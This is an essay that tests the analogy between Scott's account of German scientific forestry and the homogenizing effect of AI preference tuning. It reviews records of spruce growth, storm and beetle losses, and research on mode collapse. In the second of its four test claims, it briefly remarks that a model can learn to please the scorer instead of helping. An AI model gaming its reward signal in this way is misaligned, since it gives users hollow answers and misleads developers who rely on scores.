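# Does optimizing AI outputs for measurable quality make them alike, as scientific forestry did to forests?

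## What the comparison with forestry claims

Foresters in Prussia and Saxony developed scientific forestry between about 1765 and 1800 to get a steady and predictable supply of timber from woodland. Over the next century, German foresters replaced much of the country's mixed woodland with stands of a single species, often Norway spruce, all the same age. The companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, also work toward results they can count, such as how often people prefer one answer to another or how many tests a program passes. Several groups of researchers have reported that models trained this way give less varied answers. The comparison is that in both cases people pick an output that is easy to measure, reshape the source to produce more of it, and lose variety in the process. In the usual account, the forests' loss of variety led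 decades later to weaker growth, storm damage and pests.

The usual account of scientific forestry comes from the opening of *Seeing Like a State* (1998), political scientist James C. Scott's book about why large schemes to improve people's lives have so often gone wrong.

### Scott's account of the forest

Early modern rulers had several uses for their forests, but Scott argues, admitting to a slight exaggeration, that their officials reduced a forest to one number, the yearly income from the timber they could cut. That number left out the leaves that villagers fed to cattle, the bark they used for medicine and tanning, the fruit, the resin, the grazing, and nearly every plant and animal that nobody could sell.

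Foresters had to count trees to get the number right. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann's assistants walked side by side through a surveyed sample plot and marked every tree with a nail, using a different colour for each of five tree sizes. They subtracted the leftover nails from the starting number to get a count for each size, which the foresters used to estimate the timber in the whole forest. Mathematicians then calculated the saleable wood in a standard tree of each size, the *Normalbaum*, and drew up tables by size and age.

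After describing the forest in tables, the foresters planted one that matched them, which Scott considers the decisive step. They cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species, often to one, and planted large tracts all at once in straight rows. The result was a monoculture, a stand or field of one species or variety. In principle, a chief forester could now tell what the forest contained without leaving the office.

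Scott calls this quality legibility. A forest, a town or a population is legible when someone at a distance can count it, compare its parts and act on it. A legible metric is a number that makes this possible, such as timber volume. *The Limits of Data* (2024), by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, explains what such numbers leave out. A teacher's written comments on an essay can respond to what a particular student was trying to do, but nobody can average a thousand of them. A letter grade is easy for other institutions to use because it omits all of that context.

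The new forests did what their planners wanted. By Scott's account, they reversed a decline in the wood supply, raised the return on the land and shortened the rotation, the period from planting a stand to felling it. Less skilled crews could run them by following written rules. Norway spruce was originally a crop for restoring exhausted woods, but the profits from the first rotation were so large that few owners went back to mixed forest.

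Scott writes that the harm became obvious only after the second rotation of trees had been planted. He quotes an estimate that pure spruce lost 20 to 30 percent of its production over two or three generations. His explanation is that the first crop had grown on soil fertility built up by the old forest, and the uniform new forest no longer renewed it. Whether growth in Germany really fell like this has to be checked against forest records. Scott also gives a separate argument for variety, as a kind of insurance. A storm that flattens the old trees of one species will usually spare other species and younger trees, but a stand of identical trees has neither. Foresters tried to repair the damage piecemeal. They put up nest boxes to replace hollow trees and had schoolchildren tend transplanted ant colonies, but kept planting the same conifer.

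### Limits that Scott sets on the argument

Scott limits his criticism to how narrow the officials' view of the forest was and, above all, to their power to impose that view on the forest itself. He accepts abstraction, since almost any analysis needs it, and he sees no reason why a state forester should describe the whole ecology of a wood. By his reasoning, then, a company does nothing wrong merely by scoring its model's answers.

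Scott also says he is using the forest as a metaphor for how powerful institutions with sharply defined interests see and handle the world. A metaphor can suggest where to look for problems in language models, but it isn't evidence that they exist. When the book turns from forests to taxes, Scott says the analogy starts to break down because taxpayers, unlike trees, are political actors. Chatbot users, like taxpayers, can complain, and they can also switch to another chatbot.

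In Scott's account, the great disasters, such as Soviet collectivization, required three things besides simplification: an overconfident faith in rational planning, an authoritarian state to force the plan through, and a society too weak to resist. Competing AI companies do not fit that description well. They better fit his argument that markets homogenize just as states do, except that for capitalists "simplification must pay".

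### How a base model becomes an assistant

A language model starts as a base model, which a developer trains only to predict text. This training aims to reduce prediction error, a measure of how little probability the model gave to the words that actually came next. A base model that receives a question may answer it or continue with more questions, because both patterns are common in its training text. Post-training is everything the developer then does to turn the base model into an assistant.

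Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where the model learns to imitate example answers written by people or other models. The metric is still prediction error, as in pretraining, but on a much smaller, hand-picked body of text. Most of the simplifying happens before this training, when somebody decides what a good answer looks like.

Preference tuning works from comparisons between answers. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that developers use preference data as a proxy because nobody can write down precisely what people want from an answer. In *Lecture 8* of the accompanying course, he shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different chatbot, and asks which is better. It is easier to choose between them than to write a good one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward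 model learns from many such choices to predict people's preferences, and the developer trains the language model to score well on it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs of better and worse answers. Either way, the data record which goldfish poem the reader preferred, but not whether the reader liked its rhymes or its cheerfulness, or would have been glad to have both poems.

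Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses tasks that a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or code that has to pass a set of tests. The metric is the share of attempts that pass. It can come very close to measuring what the developer wants, which is a correct answer, but it gives no extra credit for reaching that answer by an unusual method.

These stages resemble Scott's forest to different degrees. Preference tuning is the closest match, because it reduces many things people value to one score and then trains the model to raise it. Plain text prediction is the least similar, since a base model does best by matching the mix of writing it learned from, including rare phrasings, whereas a pure reward score favours whichever answer scores highest. But prediction may also make outputs more alike. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large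 AI models are cultural and social technologies*, point out that models are most accurate about situations common in their training data and least accurate about rare or new ones. So uniform output alone does not show that preference tuning caused it.

### Alike within a model, between models, or among users

"AI makes everything sound the same" can mean at least three things. The first is homogenization within one model, where the model gives nearly the same answer every time. In its severe form, called mode collapse, a model's outputs concentrate on a few kinds of answer when many would be acceptable. The essay *Generative AI mode collapse* links mode collapse to RLHF and similar training, and gives the example of chatbots that refuse to write poems that don't rhyme. The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* notes that researchers have found such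 training can narrow the wording and content of what models write.

It may also mean that different companies' models resemble each other. This kind of homogenization can vary independently of the first. Suppose each of ten models always names the same favourite novel, but no two models name the same one. Each model is as repetitive as possible, but someone who consults all ten gets ten suggestions. If every model instead picks at random from the same list of ten novels, each gives varied answers, but switching between models adds no variety. Similarly, a landscape can be a patchwork of single-species stands that differ from one another, or every owner can plant spruce.

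Homogenization among users is growing similarity in what people themselves write, draw or think up when they work with AI. *A Theory of Information, Variation,* (2025) describes a consensus in recent research that widespread use of language models has this effect, in fields from academic writing to visual art. Similar model outputs need not make users' work similar, because people edit, reject and combine suggestions, which could preserve variety. Thousands of people could also rely on a single model whose answers are quite varied and still produce more similar work than they would have alone.

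### Writers who have applied Scott to computing

Writers on technology who draw on Scott have mostly used his work to discuss classification and concentrated power. In *Seeing Like a Finite State Machine* (2019), the political scientist Henry Farrell used it to dispute the idea that machine learning was turning China into an all-efficient technocracy. In *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (2023), Farrell and the sociologist Marion Fourcade argue that algorithms and bureaucracies both sort people into categories in order to act on them, but that machine learning discards much less information. Their example is Netflix, which places viewers in more than two thousand "microcommunities". This complicates a simple comparison with forestry, because finer measurement might let a company serve variety where the foresters removed it. But Farrell and Fourcade mainly discuss systems that rank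 and sort, and a system that sorts people finely can still produce the same text for everyone.

In *Seeing Like a Data Structure* (2024), Barath Raghavan and Bruce Schneier add that software now produces legibility automatically, sometimes in a form that the people nominally in charge cannot read. They still think the age of systems and abstractions is largely an improvement on what came before. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (2025) is more hopeful and asks whether language models could make legible the kinds of human meaning that standard metrics leave out.

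Maria Farrell and Robin Berjon make the forest central to *We Need To Rewild The Internet* (2024). They suggest that the internet's boom in the 2010s was like the first spruce harvest, a one-time yield from diversity built up over a long time. Their evidence is market concentration, such as two companies' browsers holding almost 85 percent of the world market. That is monoculture in the extended sense of many users relying on one system, and it is not evidence about whether training toward a score makes a model's answers alike.

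Writers who apply Scott's argument to AI are less sure about language models. In *High Modernism made our world*, published in Programmable Mutter after Scott's death in 2024, Henry Farrell wrote that such a model is neither a set of explicit rules, like the planner's knowledge, nor the practical know-how that Scott wanted to protect. He left open whether it would ease or worsen the problems Scott described. With Gopnik and colleagues, he wrote that large models might homogenize culture, or that people might use them to bring together previously separate perspectives. The Knight First Amendment Institute's later essay *AI as Social Technology* (2026) extends Scott's central point to AI, arguing that simplified representations can reshape the society they summarize. Van Schie and Gloerich's *Not Seeing the Data for the Trees* (2026) examines how biological and botanical metaphors affect academic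 thinking about platforms and AI.

### Four claims to test

The comparison combines four claims, and some could be true without the others. For instance, answers could become both better and more alike without anyone losing something they needed, in which case forestry would be a poor analogy.

1. Optimizing for a metric reduces variety. The direct test is to measure the same model before and after each stage of training. Some narrowing is the whole point, since nobody misses a base model's gibberish or its habit of answering a question with more questions. What counts is variety among answers that people would have accepted. A fair test also has to separate the effect of the metric from that of a narrow set of example answers.

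2. The early gains are real. Spruce plantations produced wood that people bought. The equivalent for a language model is an answer that helps someone, and a higher preference score is weaker evidence of that than a sold log is of timber, because a model can learn to please the scorer. If the gains turned out to be hollow, the problem would be a bad metric, which is a simpler fault than the one Scott describes.

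3. The lost variety did work that the metric missed. Scott's forest has two versions of this. Mixed species kept up the soil on which even the spruce depended, and they spread the risk of storms and disease. Anyone who applies the claim to language models has to name the equivalent work and show that it suffers when outputs become alike. Variety that is merely pleasant to have would not be enough, although some people may value it for its own sake.

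4. The harm comes late and is hard to see. A spruce rotation often lasts 80 to 120 years, so the foresters who planted the first crop were dead before the second one disappointed anybody. AI companies replace their models within months, and a company that has kept its base model can go back and train it differently, which no forester can do with exhausted soil. Habits of writing and thinking among users may be slower to change back. This is also the easiest of the four claims to protect from evidence, because someone can always answer an absence of harm today by saying that it is still too early. To be testable it needs a mechanism, and some sign of damage that would show up before the damage is done.

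## What happened to growth in Germany's planted spruce forests

Scott claims that the spruce plantations suffered from storms and beetles, which do visible damage, and also that each new crop grew worse than the last, which nobody could see by looking at the trees. The second claim is the closer parallel to an AI system whose answers keep scoring well while losing something useful. German foresters have measured some of the same plots since the 1870s, so we can compare Scott's account with their records.

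### The woodland before the spruce

Scientific foresters took over forests that were already degraded. Hering and Irrgang (2005), in *Conversion of substitute tree species stands and pure spruce stands*, trace the destruction of the natural spruce, fir and beech forests of Saxony's Ore Mountains to overcutting that began in the eleventh century. Villagers also grazed animals among the trees and raked up fallen leaves and needles, usually as bedding for livestock. Raking removed nutrients that would have returned to the soil as this litter rotted. Axer, Kluckow and Wagner (2022), in *Evaluation of a Restoration Approach After One Century*, blame exploitive felling, litter removal and grazing for the severe degradation of German forests in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

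Some of the customary uses that officials left out of their one number were therefore wearing the forest out. Scott describes many of the old stands of oak, beech, hornbeam and linden as badly degraded before the new forestry arrived. This complicates his explanation of the later decline, which is that the first spruce crop grew on fertility stored up by the old forest. A crop planted after generations of raking and grazing would have had much less stored fertility to use than one planted after healthy beech.

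From the sixteenth century to the early nineteenth, people across German-speaking Europe also complained of *Holznot*, a wood shortage. Governments ran competitions for more efficient stoves. In 1713 Hans Carl von Carlowitz, a Saxon mining official, proposed managing forests so that the wood would last. In the 1980s the environmental historian Joachim Radkau questioned whether there had been a general shortage, which historians had long accepted as fact and as the reason modern forestry was needed. He argued that the complaints gave the state grounds to intervene and to push out herders and resin gatherers in favour of timber buyers who paid better. Other historians, including Rolf Peter Sieferle, argued with him over how severe the shortages were and whom they affected.

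Scott credits the plantations with reversing a decline in the wood supply. If officials exaggerated that decline, reversing it was a smaller achievement. The dispute over the decline matters less for judging the state of the woods, since a region can have enough firewood and still have poor soil and thin forest.

### From counting trees to planting spruce

The new forestry was a branch of cameral science, the attempt to run a ruler's finances systematically. Foresters had previously divided a wood into as many equal plots as there were years in the trees' growth cycle and felled one plot a year. The amount of wood still varied from plot to plot, because the large trees were unevenly distributed and the maps were poor. Beckmann's nail counts and the tables for a standard tree let foresters plan by volume instead. They aimed to "deliver the greatest possible constant volume of wood", a phrase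 Scott takes from the historian Henry Lowood.

Scott argues that such tables favoured uniform planting. Uniform planting also let foresters calculate the financial rotation, the age at which another year of growth is worth less than felling the stand and starting again.

Axer and colleagues list several reasons why conifers replaced beech in the nineteenth century. Foresters had switched from taking single trees to clearing whole areas, and conifers were much easier to plant on cleared ground. Young beech suffered from frost, compacted soil and browsing deer. Conifers also earned more. Sowing them was already an old practice. Powers (1999), in *On the sustainable productivity of planted forests*, reports that the city of Nuremberg seeded several hundred hectares of burned land with pine, spruce and fir in 1368. Scott attributes the change mainly to the account books, but foresters might have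 chosen spruce for bare, frosty hillsides even without volume tables.

Scott estimates that about three-quarters of the old forest had been broadleaf. Norway spruce and Scots pine replaced much of it. Nobody in this literature disputes that the first crops yielded well, but there is disagreement about the crops that followed.

### Where the figure of 20 to 30 percent comes from

Scott's figure for the lost growth comes from *Forestry in the Federal Republic of Germany*, which the forester Richard Plochmann published in 1968. Scott found the passage in a later book, Chris Maser's *The Redesigned Forest*. Plochmann wrote that pure spruce commonly dropped one or two site classes in two or three generations, a production loss of 20 to 30 percent. A site class is a grade for how well trees grow in a place, usually based on a stand's height at a given age.

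The quoted passage contains no measurements, so the number is an experienced forester's summary. Plochmann calls the drop "a well known and frequently observed fact", and Scott adds that David Smith, a silviculture expert at Yale, confirmed the pattern. The number also applies more narrowly than it seems to when repeated, because Plochmann wrote only that "many" of the pure stands grew excellently at first and then fell back.

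Plochmann gave a detailed mechanism, which Scott put in an endnote. Spruce normally has shallow roots. When foresters planted it where broadleaf trees had grown, the first crop could send its roots down channels left by the old roots. It also fed on the mild, crumbly humus that broadleaf litter makes. By the second crop the soil had compacted, so the roots stayed near the surface and reached fewer nutrients. Spruce needles rot slowly, so they built up a layer of raw humus whose acids leached the soil and reduced the life in it. With fewer organisms to break down the needles, the raw humus built up even faster.

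If this account is right, the loss should be worst where spruce followed deep-rooted broadleaf trees on soil that compacts easily. It should be slight on loose, well-drained ground, or where spruce grows naturally.

### What Wiedemann found in Saxony

The best-known early evidence of decline is forest scientist E. Wiedemann's 1923 study of spruce in the Saxon state forests. Its title refers to falling growth and stagnation at the middle and lower elevations. In *The sustainability of wood production in plantation forestry*, Evans summarizes the study as finding that significant areas of second- and third-rotation spruce were growing poorly and looked unhealthy. Different researchers blamed insects, air pollution, monoculture and the intensity of the forestry. Evans concludes that much of the trouble came from planting spruce on unsuitable sites, but does not estimate how much other factors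 contributed.

He also gives no figure for the share of stands affected. *Evidence of productivity changes*, a later review for the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, reports that subsequent investigations did not confirm an extensive problem. According to Powers, "spruce sickness", as foresters called it, occurred on poorly drained lowland sites with heavy clay. The old root channels gradually plugged, water stood in the soil during wet seasons, and the spruce rooted so shallowly that it suffered in droughts. Powers found that on better-drained land the sickness either did not appear or appeared only where earlier use had already degraded the soil.

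Powers and Plochmann agree about the root channels but disagree about how often the process mattered. Powers relies on a 1975 review of European research, which concluded that many reported declines were more myth than fact. Where foresters had kept detailed records, the second generation had generally grown more than the first.

Powers and Evans both support planted forests, and Powers calls plantations the world's best hope of meeting its demand for wood. Not everyone has accepted their reading. Axer and colleagues, working in the same Saxon mountains, still cite Wiedemann's statement that soil degradation reduced spruce growth after repeated rotations, but they offer no new growth measurements to support it.

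The old studies' methods are another reason for caution. Evans (2000), in *Sustainability of Productivity in Successive Rotations*, notes that investigators tend to go where trees are already ailing. Forest soils vary so much over short distances that comparing one or two pairs of plots can give badly wrong results, and some soil properties change radically within a single year. Powers gives an example from Swaziland, where an early comparison of first and second crops of pine suggested a general decline. When Evans later compared more than a hundred matched plots, he found few statistically significant losses.

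A forester who measures only wood can also miss damage to the site. Evans notes that better-bred trees, fertilizer and rising carbon dioxide can all raise yields while the site gets worse.

### Raked litter, wet clay or the spruce itself

In 1920 Rebel, the head of the Bavarian forest administration, reported that litter raking had cut timber production in the state's forests by 20 to 30 percent (cited in Kandler, *The air pollution/forest decline connection*). Plochmann later gave the same range for the loss from repeated crops of pure spruce.

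The match may be a coincidence, since Rebel was describing the output of a whole region's forests and Plochmann a change between generations. But villagers kept raking until sometime between the 1930s and the 1950s, and many second-generation spruce stands therefore grew on raked ground. Raking could have caused some of the loss that foresters attributed to spruce. To separate the two effects, someone would have to compare raked and unraked spruce on the same soil over at least two rotations.

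Plantations elsewhere offer a partial substitute, because their managers changed how they treated the soil while still planting a single species. The clearest case is radiata pine in South Australia, where the forester Keeves reported in 1966 that second crops were growing far worse than first ones. FAO puts the average drop at 30 percent. Managers there had been burning the branches and debris left after felling, which destroyed organic matter and let in weeds. In experiments Powers describes, researchers left the debris and forest floor in place, and the second crop's early growth exceeded the first's. Other researchers got similar results with weed control and nitrogen fertilizer. The plantations were as uniform as before, so uniformity alone could not have caused the drop.

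Evans's own plots in Swaziland support the same conclusion. They are part of a pine monoculture of about 62,000 hectares. The owners fell the trees every 15 to 17 years, scatter the debris and replant through it. On most of the land, according to FAO, the third crop held 326 cubic metres of wood per hectare at age 13 or 14, against 294 for the second. Some of the third crop was probably of better stock, but it had also lived through a severe drought. On a smaller area with little phosphate in the soil, the second crop grew less well than the first, but the third did no worse than the second.

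Chinese fir has fared worse. Chinese researchers reported a drop of about 10 percent from the first rotation to the second, and up to a further 40 percent by the third. Harvesters there often take the whole tree and clear or burn what is left. Two of the researchers, Ding and Chen, blamed the burning and the resulting loss of nutrients and soil rather than the fir itself.

Foresters can estimate in advance how risky such removals are. Evans describes a stability ratio, which is the amount of a nutrient removed in the harvest divided by the amount stored at the site. A ratio above 0.3 raises doubts about the long term, and one above 0.5 raises doubts about the near future. The ratio was below 0.1 for a pine plantation in Tanzania and above 1 for some eucalyptus stands in the Brazilian Amazon. It gives a way to calculate what Scott called living off soil capital, but it isn't very dependable.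 Several scientists predicted from similar calculations that trees would run short of calcium, but the trees kept growing in soil where standard tests found almost none.

None of this rules out some harm from spruce. The foreign cases involve other species, mostly in warmer climates, and three Swazi rotations take about half as long as one spruce rotation. They don't test whether spruce needles slowly spoil the soil. Direct evidence that spruce changes the soil comes from Saxony, where Axer and colleagues measured the humus around groups of beech that foresters had planted among spruce about a century earlier. The layer was thinnest and most biologically active under the beech, and it thickened with distance into the spruce. The researchers also measured young beech trees, but not how much wood the spruce produced.

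On this evidence, later crops of spruce grew worse in some places, especially on wet clay and on land that people had already exhausted. The records fall well short of showing that pure spruce generally loses a fifth or more of its growth in two or three generations. The forest is therefore a weaker example of hidden, delayed harm to compare with AI than Scott's readers usually assume. The evidence also suggests looking for damage to AI outputs under particular conditions, since an average over all forest sites would have hidden the failing stands on clay.

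### Faster growth since the 1870s

Long-running plots should show whether pure stands steadily exhaust their soil. *Forest stand growth dynamics in Central Europe have accelerated since 1870* (Pretzsch, Biber and colleagues, 2014) analyses 58 experimental plots in Germany, 36 of Norway spruce and 22 of European beech. Foresters set up the first plots around 1872 and have surveyed some stands as many as 18 times.

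Growth depends heavily on a stand's age, so comparing the average for 1960 with the average for 2000 could simply show that the trees had got older. The researchers therefore fitted a model of this form:

growth = β₀ + β₁ × age + β₂ × year + β₃ × age × year + differences between sites and plots + error

Some versions used logarithms. The terms with the calendar year measure any change in how fast stands of the same age grow. If conditions had stayed the same, those terms would be close to zero.

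In a 75-year-old stand, volume growth was 10 percent higher in 2000 than in 1960 for spruce and 30 percent higher for beech. The spruce figure needs some care because the researchers fitted their spruce models only to stands of 60 years or younger and then applied them to a stand of 75. Individual trees' growth increased far more, by 32 to 77 percent, but larger trees crowd one another out sooner, and a spruce stand of a given age now contains 17 percent fewer trees. The gain in standing wood was therefore modest, with the expected maximum for a 60-year-old spruce stand rising from 760 to 810 cubic metres per hectare.

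Several conditions for growth improved over the century. Average temperature in Germany rose by about 1°C, and at four weather stations the season with days above 10°C lengthened by 22 days. Carbon dioxide in the air increased from 295 parts per million in 1900 to about 390 in 2010. The nitrogen that air and rain carry to forests from farms, traffic and industry rose from roughly 2.5 to more than 9 kilograms per hectare a year across Central Europe.

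Pretzsch and colleagues name warmth and the longer growing season as the main causes, but their own simulations suggest that this emphasis is too strong. When they replaced the climate of 1901–1930 with that of 1981–2010 and changed nothing else, the simulated stands held less wood, especially the spruce. The model produced more growth than in the past only after they added the extra carbon dioxide and nitrogen. They could rule out changes in thinning because they chose plots that foresters had thinned lightly or not at all, and they considered better-bred trees an unlikely cause.

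The end of litter raking probably also helped ordinary managed forests grow faster. Kandler and FAO both name it among the likely causes, and Kandler suspects it may have mattered more than the changes in the air. Growth in these forests has risen. In Baden-Württemberg, an official reported in 1992 that standing timber, growth and the annual cut in public forests had all increased by almost 20 percent in twenty years.

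These findings are hard to reconcile with a steady decline in spruce across Germany, but they don't show that monoculture is harmless. Each of the 58 plots, whether beech or spruce, held a single species, so the study compares monocultures with their own past, not with mixed stands.

Outside causes of faster growth can also hide the effects of declining soil. If worse soil had cut the growth of a second spruce crop by 10 percent while nitrogen, carbon dioxide and warmth raised it by 22 percent, the stand would have grown about 10 percent faster than its predecessor (0.90 × 1.22 ≈ 1.10), and the forester would have seen only an improvement. No one has shown that this happened on the German plots, but their overall growth figures could not rule it out. AI developers face the same difficulty when they judge a new model by its total score. More computing power and better data can raise the score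 of a model that has lost something in training, and only a comparison that holds computing power and data constant would reveal the loss.

The choice of plots matters even more, because Pretzsch and colleagues left out those that storms or bark beetles had damaged. That makes sense for a study of growth, and their results describe how fast a pure stand grows if it survives. But an owner also needs to know how likely it is to survive. The measurements also predate the heavy spruce losses that began in 2018.

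Finally, measuring growth in cubic metres leaves out the wood's density and strength. Wood in Central Europe has become less dense in recent decades, so the extra volume overstates the gain in mass. At a given trunk diameter and ring width, the wood is also weaker and the tree less able to withstand wind.

### The forest-death alarm of the 1980s

Scott writes that the German word *Waldsterben*, or forest death, came into use for the worst cases of failing monoculture. Most Germans who remember the word would connect it with acid rain. Kandler dates the term to the early 1980s, when several scientists announced that a new disease was spreading through the forests of Germany and other parts of Europe. They claimed that it affected all tree species and thought the most likely cause was stress from air pollution. Some expected the spruce and silver fir of the Black Forest to be dead within ten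 years. In 1983 a forestry board predicted that owners would have to fell an extra 10 million cubic metres of timber the next year, about a fifth of West Germany's annual harvest.

From 1984 the government published yearly surveys in which inspectors graded trees on a grid of plots four kilometres apart by how much foliage was missing. Through 1992 the inspectors found no rise in tree deaths and no steady shift from light damage to severe. Broadleaf trees began to look worse than conifers in 1987, and considerably worse by the early 1990s. A disease of spruce plantations would have produced the opposite pattern. Kandler also reports that German forests were growing faster in these years than they had earlier in the century.

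Pollution did kill trees in some places. Sulphur dioxide from lignite-burning industry destroyed conifers along the ridge of the Ore Mountains, and the press printed photographs of the ridge as typical pictures of *Waldsterben*. Elsewhere the damage did not match the pattern of pollution. In the industrial Ruhr region, sulphur dioxide levels fell from more than 200 micrograms per cubic metre in the 1960s to about 30 in the late 1980s, so the alarm started after the air had become much cleaner. Kandler, a committed critic of the pollution theory, had stronger evidence that the predicted mass death never came than that pollution contributed little or nothing to the thinning crowns.

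Either way, the episode provides almost no evidence about monoculture, and Scott should not have counted it among the results of planting spruce. It does show how easily people can mistake a normal fluctuation for a delayed catastrophe. Before 1983 no inventory had recorded how thin the crowns of German trees were, so nobody knew what was normal. In 1924 Rebel estimated that 21 to 51 percent of the forest area in various parts of Bavaria was endangered or irreversibly diseased, and called the condition heat disease. Kandler points out that this is in the same range as the damage that alarmed people sixty years later.

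### Foresters who objected at the time

German foresters were warning about disease and impoverished soil in single-species stands by the 1880s, before many of the first plantations had reached felling age. Karl Gayer, the best known of these critics, argued for mixed forest that renewed itself from its own seed. Axer and colleagues cite foresters who looked for alternatives between 1895 and 1935, after storms and insects had repeatedly devastated the conifers. One of them, Rebel, ran Bavaria's forests.

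The argument also reached Sweden, where Henrik Hesselman, a botanist who became director of the Swedish Institute of Experimental Forestry, wanted forests to produce as much timber as they sustainably could. In 1905 he proposed a "fully rational" treatment of Sweden's wood meadows, which meant growing mixtures of ash, oak, maple, elm and other trees according to each one's need for light and nutrients. After touring continental forests in 1921, he contrasted a "biological" forestry that began with the soil with a "mathematical" forestry concerned only with figures and yields. He compared the mathematical foresters' trees to soldiers in straight lines, an image Scott also used about 75 years later. Hesselman objected that such stands were unprofitable as well as lifeless.

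In northern Sweden, Hesselman recommended clear-cutting, a practice now associated with industrial forestry, because he believed that sunlight on the cold ground would stimulate soil bacteria to release nitrogen. He advised against it elsewhere in the country, and he condemned pure conifer stands on old beech land in the south as abominations. He wanted a method fitted to each site. This is close to the practical, local knowledge that Scott accuses planners of ignoring, but Hesselman presented it as the more scientific way to raise yields.

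Environmental historians have used examples like this to criticize Scott's account. They argue that he groups together foresters from different countries and periods, and treats clear-cutting, even-aged stands and monoculture as practices that every believer in rational forestry accepted together. Scott mentions the disagreement within Germany in an endnote. He argues there that the plantations' early success made the utilitarian view dominant, and that officials chose from a mixed tradition whatever made forests easier to read, manage and profit from.

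That endnote holds up better against the criticism than Scott's main text does. Hesselman's writings show that a forest scientist could conclude from his research that mixed woodland was better, but they aren't evidence of what landowners planted, and others later used his research to support large-scale clear-cutting and fertilizing in Sweden. Hering and Irrgang report that a few specialists tried to introduce a more ecological forestry in the Ore Mountains and soon failed for economic reasons. These specialists had the knowledge that Scott says foresters' tables left out, but they had no way to make it profitable while the first spruce crops were still selling so well.

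## Pests, storms and disease in uniform forests and crops

The long-running German plots show how fast pure spruce grows when it survives, but much of Germany's spruce died between 2018 and 2020.

### How a local loss becomes a general one

Suppose a region has 100 stands of trees, and each has a 10 percent chance of dying in the next decade. On average the region will lose ten, whatever their species. If the stands live or die independently, it will usually lose between four and sixteen. If all of them have the same weakness, so that whatever kills one kills the rest, the region has a 90 percent chance of losing nothing and a 10 percent chance of losing everything.

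A standard formula covers the cases in between:

variance of the share lost = p(1 − p) × [1/n + (1 − 1/n) × ρ]

Here n is the number of stands, p is each stand's chance of dying, and ρ is the correlation between the fates of any two stands. When ρ is 0, the standard deviation for 100 stands is 3 percentage points, and adding stands reduces it. When ρ is 0.3, it is about 17 points, and even a million stands would not bring it below 16. A large area of identical forest therefore gets little protection from its size.

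Pests and diseases can also raise the average loss, because they spread. If a fungus spreads from each sick plant to three neighbours, and all the plants are susceptible, one case becomes three, then nine, then 27. If only one plant in four is susceptible, each case causes 0.75 new ones on average, and the outbreak dies out. Real spores and beetles spread less regularly, but the example shows why a little mixing may do almost nothing. If a grower replaced a tenth of the plants with a resistant kind, each case would still cause 2.7 new ones on average. The grower would have to replace more than two-thirds to stop the fungus.

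Planting everything at once adds to the risk because the trees mature together, and spruce bark beetles and storms mostly kill large, mature trees. Trees outside their natural range may also be near the limit of the heat or dryness they can stand, and one hot or dry summer can push all of them past it.

### The bark beetle in the drought of 2018 to 2020

The European spruce bark beetle is a native insect that breeds under the bark of Norway spruce. The forest scientist Tomáš Hlásny explains in the European Forest Institute's *How bark beetles became a forest crisis?* (2026) that bark beetles and conifers have lived together for about 100 million years. Spruces defend themselves mainly with resin, but the beetles release pheromones that attract more beetles until there are too many for the tree to repel. The beetles normally kill old or weakened trees, which lets light into the forest and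 leaves dead wood for other animals. In the past, big outbreaks usually followed windstorms.

A major storm hit Germany in early 2018, and three years of severe drought began. Spruces short of water produced less resin, so beetles were able to kill trees that would otherwise have resisted. The heat also let the beetles breed faster. The German Environment Agency's *FW-I-6 + 7* (2023), part of a monitoring report on climate adaptation, gives the usual rate as two generations a summer, with up to 80 eggs per female. If half the young are female and all survive, one female's second generation has 3,200 beetles, and a third would have 128,000. Most beetles die before breeding, but the agency also estimates that one female can have a six-figure number of descendants in a year like 2018.

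Much of the spruce grew in places that had become too warm and dry for it. Hlásny writes that foresters had planted it far beyond its native mountains and northern forests, often in large even-aged stands that gave beetles plenty of hosts and few obstacles.

The agency reports that the volume of beetle-damaged timber after the drought was 189 times the average for 1998–2017. It compiled the data separately for eight federal states, so this figure may be for the worst-hit state rather than the whole country.

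Germany's National Forest Inventory gives a firmer measure of the damage. Field crews measure trees at fixed points across the country about every ten years, and they measured more than 520,000 in the latest round. *Results of the 2022 National Forest Inventory* (Riedel, 2024) reports that spruce lost 460,000 hectares between the 2012 and 2022 inventories, leaving 2.3 million. The growing stock of spruce, the volume of wood in living trees, was 220 million cubic metres, or 18.2 percent, lower than in 2017. Pine is now Germany's most common tree, and the growing stock of pine, beech and oak increased over the decade.

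In *Tree species–specific forest canopy cover loss in Germany (2018–2024)*, Wegler, Thonfeld and colleagues combined monthly satellite images of canopy loss with a map of the dominant tree species in 2016. Spruce forests lost 18.6 percent of their area in seven years, including 4 percent in 2020 alone. Pine lost 7.4 percent, and beech and oak about 1 percent each. An owner clear-felling and replanting on an 80- to 120-year rotation would fell 6 to 9 percent over the same period. The pine losses are therefore close to an ordinary harvest, while the spruce losses are two to three times what an ordinary harvest would remove.

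The satellite method probably overstates the contrast with beech and oak, because it counts planned felling along with dead trees and often misses single trees that die among living ones, as broadleaf trees tend to do. Wegler and colleagues cite a study from central Germany that found about 7 percent of beech trees and 50 percent of spruces died in the drought of 2018 and 2019. That ratio of about seven to one is still large, but much smaller than eighteen to one.

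More recent data suggest that the damage is continuing. *Waldökosystembericht 2026 der Wald-Allianz* (Ibisch, Welle and colleagues, 2026), a satellite study for an alliance of forestry and environmental groups, counts at least 600,000 hectares of damaged forest in ten years. Conifers make up 80 percent of that area but only a little over half of the forest. The area of new damage shrank after 2022 but grew again between 2025 and 2026.

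### How much of the damage came from uniformity

These figures all compare one species with another. They show that spruce was riskier to plant than beech, but a pure beech forest came through the drought fairly well, and spruces in a mixed forest would have been short of water too. Hlásny attributes the crisis to a combination of vulnerable forests, rapid warming and beetles that benefit from both. Some recent outbreaks have started after drought, without a storm.

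The regional figures also point to causes other than uniformity. Spruce covers about two-fifths of Bavaria's forest, but the state lost only 7 percent of its spruce area, whereas Saxony-Anhalt, which had little spruce, lost 77 percent. These losses suggest that a large share of spruce is not enough to cause a collapse. Many of Bavaria's spruces grow in or near the Alps, where the climate suits them better. Wegler and colleagues warn that Bavaria could still suffer similar losses in a comparable drought.

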